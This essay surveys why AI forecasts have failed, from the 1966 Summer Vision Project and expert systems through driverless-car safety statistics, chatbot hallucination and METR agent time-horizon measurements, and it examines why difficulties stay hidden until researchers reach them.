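Seeing feels even easier than reading a story about a toy box. On 7 July 1966 Seymour Papert circulated a plan, *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), for MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". That goal is more modest than solving vision in one summer, as the plan is often retold, but the timetable is still remarkable.

The finished system was to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and then name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. In July the group would handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces, against a plain background. In August it would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing and coloured bands, and then to tools and cups. Papert divided the work into ten parts that people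 could work on independently.

The plan's method shows why August was so much harder than July. The program would measure the light at each point through colour filters and join neighbouring points into a region if their surface properties were roughly constant. Each face of a plain brick gives one region, but every letter and band on a cigarette packet gives its own, and the program needs some way to group them as one object. A shadow splits a face in two, and a grey brick in front of a grey wall may not produce a separate region at all. People can interpret such scenes because they know what packets, print and shadows are, but they can't say how they do it, so the students had no procedure to write into a program.

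In December 1970 the laboratory was still working on the problem, and *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970), a request for military research money, gave the Vision Project its own chapter. Papert's dates were a work plan, so they count as a forecast only in a loose sense. But they show that going from a plain brick to a cup looked like a small step to a very able researcher who had not yet tried it.

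### Expert systems

During the 1970s many researchers gave up on general intelligence for the time being and tried to write down what an expert knows about one narrow job. The resulting programs, called expert systems, worked well enough to make money. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook account of R1, a program that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers. By 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems in use, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development.

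An expert system consists largely of if-then rules. A simplified rule for R1's job might be "If a cabinet contains a module that needs power, no power supply is free, and there is room for another, then add a power supply of the right voltage to the order." The programmer interviews an expert, writes rules like this, runs them on old orders and shows the results to the expert, who spots the mistakes. Each mistake reveals something the expert knew but hadn't mentioned, and the programmer adds another rule.

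The procedure can come close to completion if the job is self-contained enough. Digital's computers were made of catalogued parts, and its own engineers had decided how the parts fitted together, so a person could in principle state nearly everything that mattered. Medicine is less self-contained. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections and did well on the cases it was built for. In 1984 John McCarthy reported that, when given the case of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient might well die of dehydration first. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs but no general knowledge of patients or death, and it could not detect that this case lay outside its rules.

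R1's savings were therefore poor evidence of how quickly expert systems would spread to open-ended work. In 1981 Japan announced the "Fifth Generation" project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States set up a research consortium in response. Ten years later neither country had built such a computer. Still, the companies that bought expert systems for narrow jobs had often made a sensible purchase.

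### Learning instead of listing

Researchers made progress when they stopped trying to write the knowledge down. In 1987 a group at IBM began using millions of words from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, to work out which expressions in the two languages correspond. Prószéky credits large collections of text like this with changing the field in the 1990s.

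In a made-up example, "pen" appears in 1,000 English sentences, and the French versions have *stylo*, the writing instrument, in 900 and *parc*, the playpen, in 100. A program with only these counts should always choose *stylo*. But if "toy" appears in 50 of those sentences, and 45 of the 50 have *parc*, the program should choose *parc* whenever "toy" is nearby. It then translates "pen" correctly in Bar-Hillel's story without any information about sizes. It still fails on the inkstand pair, where the neighbouring words are identical, so his objection holds against this simple kind of counting.

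Neural networks, which became the main method of machine translation in the mid-2010s, can also use word order. A network contains a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer, such as the next word in a text or a human translation, and adjusts the values to reduce the error. Nobody enters the size of a playpen, but sentences about one thing being inside another mostly describe possible situations, and a network that predicts enough of them correctly ends up treating "the inkstand was in the pen" differently from "the pen was in the inkstand".

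Today's language models translate the story of John's box without difficulty. This is weak evidence that they have overcome the obstacle, because the sentence has been in print since 1960 and is certainly in their training data. They also handle many ordinary sentences that raise the same problem and that nobody has discussed, which is stronger evidence.

Image recognition followed a similar course. In a 2012 contest, programs had to identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. One neural network learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, without being told what a shadow is. It failed on roughly 15% of the pictures, while the best competing method failed on 26%. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that most of the scientific ideas behind this success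 dated from the 1980s. He thinks it took until 2012 because the method needed graphics processors, which researchers had only recently begun to use for AI.

Bar-Hillel would have been surprised by the route, because he had warned translation researchers against overestimating statistics. He had good reason to, given the small, hand-made word counts of 1959. But in the same survey he wrote that machines unable to learn, in a sophisticated sense, would never translate consistently well. He had identified what was missing, although nobody at the time knew how to supply it. He also gave a warning about errors that still holds. If a program is right about 95% of the time and always writes smoothly, he argued, its readers will have few clues to which passages are wrong.

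### Moravec's paradox and robots

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that it feels effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought people find it difficult because they are still bad at it, not because it is especially difficult in itself.

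Herbert Simon noticed something similar in 1960. Muehlhauser records that Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage over machines in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings. Simon was right about which work would be hardest to automate, but his twenty-year forecast for it was far too short.

Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it mainly reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and many seem to be hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind. If 100 tasks were easy for both, 100 hard for both, 100 easy only for people and 100 easy only for machines, knowing how hard people find a task would not help predict how hard it is for a machine. But if researchers ignored the first two groups, the remaining 200 tasks would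 all fit the paradox.

The evolutionary explanation fits the cases above badly. Language is very young compared with sight, so translation should have been much easier than vision. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s failed at both, and the breakthrough in recognising objects came slightly before neural networks took over translation. A defender can answer that translation relies on much older knowledge of the physical world, as Bar-Hillel's box example shows. That may well be true, but it makes chess the exception, and defenders can explain almost any result if they decide afterwards how much old knowledge a task requires. The paradox is a useful warning against assuming that what feels easy will be easy to program, but it does not predict which tasks will prove difficult or for how long.

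Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, offers a more useful explanation in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), which treats the paradox as a shortage of data. Nobody writes online about how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone can already do it and nobody could put it into words. Web text therefore contains plenty of knowledge about playpens but very little about scrubbing. On this view, machines will first acquire the skills that people have recorded in large quantities, and a forecaster can check in advance which skills those are.

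In December 2025 the company tested its latest model on household tasks that another roboticist, Benjie Holson, had proposed as a "Robot Olympics". The tasks included using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a sock inside out. For most tasks the company needed less than nine hours of new training data. Its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. They managed the hardest task in three of the five categories. The hardest tasks in the other two were physically impossible for them, since the gripper was too wide to fit into a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

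For comparison, the company gave the same new data to a standard model that had learned from images and text but not from large amounts of robot data. The model failed at every task and completed 9% of the steps on average. This supports the explanation, although the company ran the test itself and has a product to promote. An outsider chose the tasks, which reduces the concern about bias.

A success rate of 52% is impressive for tasks that no robot had been shown doing before, but it's far too low for housework. If the attempts are independent, a robot would complete two such tasks in a row 27% of the time, and five in a row 4% of the time. The company says it did not try to maximize the success rate, so it could probably have done better even then. Robots also face obstacles unrelated to knowledge, as the sleeve shows.

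In January 2026, Narayanan thought that reasoning well enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and research was also an unsolved problem. One reason he suggests is that a program can play millions of chess games and immediately learn who won, while nobody can quickly judge millions of legal arguments. He gives no measurements, though, and AI systems have changed a good deal since January.

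### An obstacle to a method or to a task

Bar-Hillel was right that a translator has to know that toy boxes do not fit into writing pens. The task requires such knowledge, so today's systems need it too. He was also right that programmers could never write all of it down, but this obstacle disappeared for researchers who used a different method. He wrongly concluded from the failure of one method that success was unattainable "altogether", and Dreyfus made the same mistake about chess.

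Whether an obstacle is inherent in a task is easier to tell afterwards, but forecasters can get a clue from whether people already do the task. People translate, recognise cups and scrub pans, so some method for doing these things exists. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that a fast, exact method exists for NP-complete problems, and the obstacle there is probably inherent in the task.

A forecaster can know that an obstacle is specific to one method without knowing when a better method will arrive. Bar-Hillel (1962) reported that some researchers saw no way out of the impasse without "a radical change in the whole approach". They were right, but the change took about thirty years. Anyone who extrapolates a performance trend past the limits of the current method is therefore assuming, often without saying so, that a replacement will appear in time.

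How reasonable it is to predict a date depends on what is missing. In 1960 researchers lacked the method itself, so any date was a guess. In 1988, when Moravec published his observation, most of the ideas were in print, but researchers lacked fast enough hardware, whose progress they could measure. Robotics now seems to lack mainly data. A company can count the hours of data it has recorded, but nobody yet knows how many hours robots will need to do housework dependably.

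## Rare cases: the obstacle between a demonstration and dependable use

An AI system can complete a task in a demonstration years before anyone can rely on it. In the demonstration, it has to succeed once, or most of the time, under conditions its makers know. To be dependable, it also has to handle rare cases, which are individually uncommon but together frequent enough that failing on them makes it unreliable. Forecasts for driverless cars and truthful chatbots failed largely because of this difference, which also matters now for forecasts about AI agents.

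### How small failure rates multiply

If a task has 100 steps and a system gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. The difference is hard to see in a short test. Someone who watches the worse system perform 50 steps has a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
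|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These figures assume that steps fail independently and that one mistake ruins the task. If a system catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%.

Rare cases also slow improvement. Suppose a robot taxi fails on about 4% of its trips. Ten kinds of situation each cause a failure once in 1,000 trips, 100 kinds once in 10,000, 1,000 kinds once in 100,000, and 10,000 kinds once in a million. Each group contributes one percentage point to the failure rate. Even on the generous assumption that engineers permanently fix each kind of situation after meeting it once, the failure rate is 3.3% after 1,000 trips, 2.3% after 10,000, 1.3% after 100,000 and 0.4% after a million. Each further reduction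 of one percentage point takes roughly ten times as much driving as the one before.

A forecaster who extended the one-point fall in the rate between trip 1,000 and trip 10,000 in a straight line would expect no failures by about trip 30,000, but in this example the rate is still 1.8% at that point.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Even after engineers have made failures rare, showing that they are rare takes a great deal of testing. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

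In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to cover about three times that distance, 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

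Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the same rule, their true death rate could have been as high as 231 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. They were probably much safer than that, but 1.3 million miles was too few to show it. Paddock said in a statement carried by Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would not be enough for statistical conclusions. That is true for deaths, but injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so under four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

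Far more driving is needed once deaths occur. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same 100 cars 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. After a software update, miles driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

The need to prove safety does not by itself explain why driverless cars were late. A company starting in 2016 could have driven 275 million miles by 2020 with about 314 cars in constant use. That would have been expensive but possible for a large carmaker, if its cars had been good enough to drive that far without a death.

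### The driverless cars of 2020

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects forecasts that driverless cars would arrive in 2020. In 2015 *The Guardian* told readers in a headline that they would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. In 2016 *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and several carmakers chose that year as their launch date. In 2019 Elon Musk said that within a year Tesla would have over a million cars with full self-driving.

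None of these forecasts came true. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public in part of suburban Phoenix. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software still needed a person to supervise it. When Tesla began offering taxi rides in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in each car.

The headlines are poor evidence of what engineers expected. Musk's forecast is a better test, since he ran the company and gave a date and a reason. He argued that Tesla's cars already had the necessary hardware and that only the software still had to improve. He left out how long the software would take to handle rare cases.

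Accident investigations show the technical obstacles more exactly. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it started predicting her path from scratch. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee at the wheel, who was there to catch such failures, was looking at a phone.

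In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the right response to a minor collision, but the engineers had not prepared the car for a collision that left a person underneath it.

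Mitchell's general explanation fits these cases. Systems that learn from data often pick up statistical shortcuts that work on familiar examples, and they make unpredictable errors when a situation differs from those examples. Kalra and Paddock had warned in 2016 that bad weather and complex surroundings might cause difficulty. Waymo avoided some of this difficulty by starting in a dry city with wide, regular streets and limiting its cars to areas it had mapped in detail. This reduced the number of rare cases the cars could meet, so the company could open a taxi service long before anyone could sell a car that drives itself everywhere.

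Regulation explains little of the original delay. In March 2018, Arizona's governor formally allowed cars to drive with nobody inside, so a company with a car ready for Phoenix in 2019 could have used it there. Cost became decisive later, at least for Cruise. California suspended Cruise's permits after the 2023 accident, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. For Cruise, a technical failure came first and made the regulatory and financial problems worse.

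By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that their rate of crashes with serious injuries was about 90% below that of human drivers in the same areas. This is far more driving than the RAND calculation requires for injuries, but still too little for deaths, because human drivers at the 2013 national rate would cause only about 1.4 deaths over that distance and would have a 25% chance of causing none.

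Waymo's cars still encountered rare cases after all that driving. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of them stopped in the road. They could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, who fell behind when too many requests came at once. The same month, Waymo issued a software recall because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. The school district had counted at least 19 such incidents, several of them after an update meant to fix the problem.

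### False statements by language models

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, forecast that hallucinations, or false statements by language models, would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz reports in *AI gets accurate* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet Suleyman $25,000. According to Marcus, Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. An answer with ten independent statements is entirely correct 11% of the time if each statement has a 20% chance of being false, and 82% of the time if each has a 2% chance.

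Crovitz, whose company NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sources, was also optimistic, predicting that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024 because companies and governments would pay for trustworthy answers. In April of that year, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported a similar forecast from a former Google researcher. A commercial incentive is a good reason to expect people to work on a problem, but we can't tell from it how long the work will take.

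By late 2025, few people thought the problem was solved. Traders on a play-money prediction market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, put the chance at 8% in November. The market's creator would decide what counted as "fixed", so the figure is only a rough measure of opinion.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a two-part explanation, starting with a model that has learned only to imitate its training text. If it could generate only true statements, people could also use it to sort true statements from false ones, so generating only true statements is at least as hard as sorting. Some facts follow no pattern that would help with the sorting. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, for example, so a model can know the date only if it has seen it, preferably more than once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training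 text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the correct title or year.

A model could still avoid false statements by answering "I don't know". The second part of the explanation is that developers train and compare models on tests that discourage this answer. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, and a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is, say, more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each mistake. A model that is 80% confident would then score an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1,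 points by answering, and zero by answering "I don't know".

A comparison OpenAI published with the paper supports the second part. On a set of difficult factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, but it would rank below the older one if they were scored only on correct answers.

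In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots repeated false claims more often after they stopped declining to answer. In August 2024, ten leading chatbots repeated false news claims in 18% of tests and declined to answer in 31%. A year later, they answered every time and repeated false claims in 35%. Counting only the tests they answered, the rate rose from 26% to 35%. These rates are much higher than a person would see in everyday use, because NewsGuard chooses claims already circulating as misinformation and writes some of its prompts to elicit them.

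Suleyman's forecast failed on any ordinary reading, though on his own reading it may have come true for easy questions but not for hard ones. The obstacle also differs from the one facing driverless cars, because developers can reduce false statements immediately by making models answer less often. Reducing them without losing useful answers is harder, and none of these forecasts included a limit on how many useful answers could be lost.

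Experts disagree about whether the problem has a solution. The linguist Emily Bender said in 2023, "This isn't fixable". Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accepts that no model can avoid every false statement, but argues that developers can make such statements as rare as they like with enough good training data. If Suzuki is right, a solution is possible in theory, but forecasters can't use the theory to predict when it will arrive, because it depends on the amount of data, and data is scarce for facts that people rarely write down.

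### AI agents at 50% and 80%

An AI agent's time horizon depends on the success rate one requires. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this dependence. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a skilled human would take. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

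In this model, the 80% time horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides it by another ten. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, and METR measured 15. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the method, reported that 80% horizons were generally a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, while the constant-risk model predicts about a third.

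The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its published measurements in December 2025. METR's announcement, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, while the constant-risk model predicts 93 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released shortly before, had a shorter 50% horizon (2 hours 42 minutes) but a longer 80% horizon (32 minutes).

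METR attributed the gap to Opus 4.5's unusually good performance on the longer tasks. One commenter pointed out that the model solved about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours, most of which were about cybersecurity. The suite had few long tasks, and METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The true gap may therefore have been considerably smaller or larger than the two headline figures suggest.

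In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. This is one executive's impression, not a measurement, but the gap between demonstrations and dependable use could easily produce it. Someone who sees an agent finish a five-hour task may expect it to handle half-hour tasks without supervision, but at an 80% success rate it would still fail one in five of them.

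### Which tasks fail

A 50% success rate can reflect both differences between tasks and inconsistent results on the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Differences of this kind between tasks widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a 90% chance of success per hour of human work, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. At one hour, its average success rate is 50%. If every task had the same risk of failure per minute, the 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, but with this mixture it is 12. The success rate also declines more slowly on long tasks. At two hours, the rate is 41% instead of 25%, because the successes come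 almost entirely from the easy half.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew his constant-risk model after Gus Hamilton found that a curve with declining risk fitted every AI model better. Declining risk would mean that an agent that has got through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each remaining minute. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao shows mathematically that such a curve cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as in the example above, produces the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

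Repeated runs provide better evidence. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. He also cites an estimate that for an agent to succeed four times in a row half the time, a task has to be 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the risk per minute were constant, it would have to be four times shorter. In his own analysis, Zhao found no sign that risk declines within a task, and some evidence for a few leading models that it rises, though only under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

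When an agent fails consistently on certain kinds of task rather than at random, someone who gives it the same kind of task every day can find out whether it works and then rely on it. But rerunning a failed task will often not help, and someone with varied work cannot easily tell in advance which tasks will fail. Like the driverless car in a mapped suburb, the agent becomes dependable sooner if its users can restrict it to familiar cases.

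### Is dependable use only delayed?

An optimist can accept all these figures and reply that reliability is improving on its own trend, so dependable use will still come, but later. Kwa, West and colleagues provide the best support for this. In their data, the 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, every 204 days compared with every 207. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured them because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

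If the rates are the same, the delay can be calculated from the doubling time. A horizon that is 10.7 times shorter, as for Opus 4.5, is 3.4 doublings behind. The delay is then 24 months if horizons double every seven months, as they did when Ord wrote his first paper, and 14 months if they double every four. For 99% reliability, the constant-risk model gives a delay of about six doublings, which is three and a half years at the slower rate and two at the faster one.

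Later measurements also support the optimist's view. The 80% horizon seemed stuck at around half an hour in late 2025, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), puts it at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable because METR had changed its set of tasks, but that change is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

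The calculation is much less certain at higher success rates, because it depends on the shape of a curve where METR has little data. Ord compared two curves that fit the data about equally well and found that their 99% horizons differed by a factor of 20. That difference alone equals 4.3 doublings, which would take 17 to 30 months at the two rates above. For Opus 4.5, extrapolating with the constant-risk model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while extrapolating with a curve of METR's type through Opus 4.5's two measured points gives about seven seconds.

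Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not mean equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI systems, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth in 80% horizons took place in the easier two-to-30-minute range.

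Naam's main objection is that the trend describes tests rather than work. Using figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own research, he estimated that AI completes tasks with 80% success when they are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The benchmark trend would suggest task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and by one estimate that Naam cites, an expert may be up to ten times faster. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, the task lengths suggested by the trend would be about four and three times as long as Naam's estimates.

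The slow growth is harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to hand over. If they give better models harder work, the success rate on real tasks can stay flat while the models improve. Repeating the same real tasks with each new model would settle the question, but Naam's figures do not come from such a test. They do show that a forecast of AI's use in research based on the benchmark alone would have been much too early so far.

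METR has begun to test models on less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its November results, which Newsroom America summarises in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The optimist's reply is therefore well supported for tasks that a computer can check, at success rates up to about 80%, but nobody has yet measured a reliability trend that could be extrapolated for work that only an expert can judge.

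## Why difficulties stay hidden until the work reaches them

Chess, translation and driving turned out to be hard for different reasons, but in each case capable people discovered how hard only after someone had set a date. One explanation is that nobody can fully foresee such obstacles. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. Researchers solve the easy parts of a problem first, so their early speed is misleading.
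2. They can state some later problems only after they have solved earlier ones.
3. Planners count the steps they know about and leave out the rest.
4. Researchers have reasons to report success.

Only the premise about later problems would make an obstacle impossible to foresee. The other premises describe mistakes that a careful forecaster could in principle avoid.

### Starting with the easy parts

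Suppose a project has ten parts. The easiest takes a month, and each of the others takes 50% longer than the one before. A team that works from easiest to hardest will finish five parts in about 13 months and may expect to finish the other five in another 13. Those five will take about 100. Bar-Hillel saw something like this in machine translation, where researchers had quickly solved the simplest problems and were left with the hard ones.

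Dreyfus called the underlying mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes his definition of it as the claim that since the first work on computer intelligence "we have been inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that any improvement counts as progress. She finds the same idea in later descriptions of Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that already used the term and explained that people who tried to take the next step had usually run into the combinatorial explosion.

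Some early successes are real steps towards general ability, though. Deep Blue's special chips were useful only for chess, but developers built GPT-3's successors in broadly the same way as GPT-3, and those models now complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. GPT-3 therefore looks much more like such a step than it did when Mitchell was writing in 2021. Success on a simple task is some evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how much work remains.

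A forecaster can learn more by checking how quickly the effort grows as the tasks get harder. In the ten-part project, the fifth part took five times as long as the first, so anyone who had timed each part could have extrapolated the slowdown and forecast correctly. Early speed can also lead forecasters to expect too little progress. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that people tend to extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, which makes most prophecies "far too conservative".

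### Names that hide the gap

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

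Mitchell extends this complaint to benchmarks. By 2021 the best systems had outscored people on tests with names like the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only a narrow version of reading, and systems could do well on many such tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts. A forecaster who relied on the tests' names would have wrongly concluded that reading was solved.

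*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws a similar lesson from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The organisers understood ideas such as abstraction informally and could capture a little of that understanding in a formal model. They seem to have concluded that they could capture the rest in the same way.

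Mitchell accepts that such names are shorthand but thinks they influence even specialists, who might be expected to know the names' limits. She supports this with quotations rather than measurements, so it is hard to say how much damage the names do. In any case, a bad name hides an obstacle only until someone tries the program on material from outside the benchmark, which researchers can do at any time.

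Mitchell describes two further fallacies. One is to assume that whatever people do quickly must be simple. Herbert Simon, for example, held that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time needed to recognise your mother. In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said that almost any mental task requiring less than a second of thought could probably be automated then or soon. The other is to assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a computer without a body could have all of it. This one is harder to assess, because language models have advanced a long way without bodies, and the slow progress of robots may have more to do with a lack of data.

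### Problems that nobody can state yet

Some obstacles appear only when a system works well enough to run into them. Nobody could have measured how often chatbots invent facts before chatbots could write fluently. Waymo did not learn that a power cut could overwhelm its remote staff until it had many driverless taxis operating in San Francisco.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general argument of this kind in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. The claim about knowledge is almost a matter of logic, because someone who could say today exactly what researchers will discover in ten years would already have made the discovery. Likewise, a forecaster in 1960 who could have described precisely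 how a machine would learn to translate would have had the missing method.

Popper thought his argument excluded only those predictions about society that depend on knowledge people do not yet have. The argument also concerns the content of a discovery, rather than whether or when it will happen. A publisher can safely predict that next year's mathematics journals will contain new theorems without being able to prove any of them. A forecaster might likewise use how long similar problems took to estimate when a problem will be solved, without knowing the solution.

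An obstacle is also easier to describe than its solution. In 1963 Shannon wrote that first-rate machine translation would need "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" of the text, and that this step was formidable and might take some time. He identified the problem decades before anyone solved it. The Dartmouth organisers already knew in 1955 that exhaustive search was inefficient and that formal and informal languages differ. They described several of the later problems correctly but underestimated their difficulty.

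Popper's argument that nobody can foresee a new idea doesn't favour pessimists either, because it also means that nobody can foresee the idea failing to arrive. Shannon gave the example of a prophet who predicts faster trains but dismisses the aeroplane as too fanciful. On its own, the argument justifies wider error bars in both directions, not later predicted dates.

How wide a forecast's error bars should be depends on the kind of work required. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", which takes effort and resources but no new idea, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable. Their best example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which averages out the efforts of many engineers. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove since the nineteenth century.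 If human-level AI needs several ideas of that difficulty, a forecast of when it will arrive deserves very little confidence.

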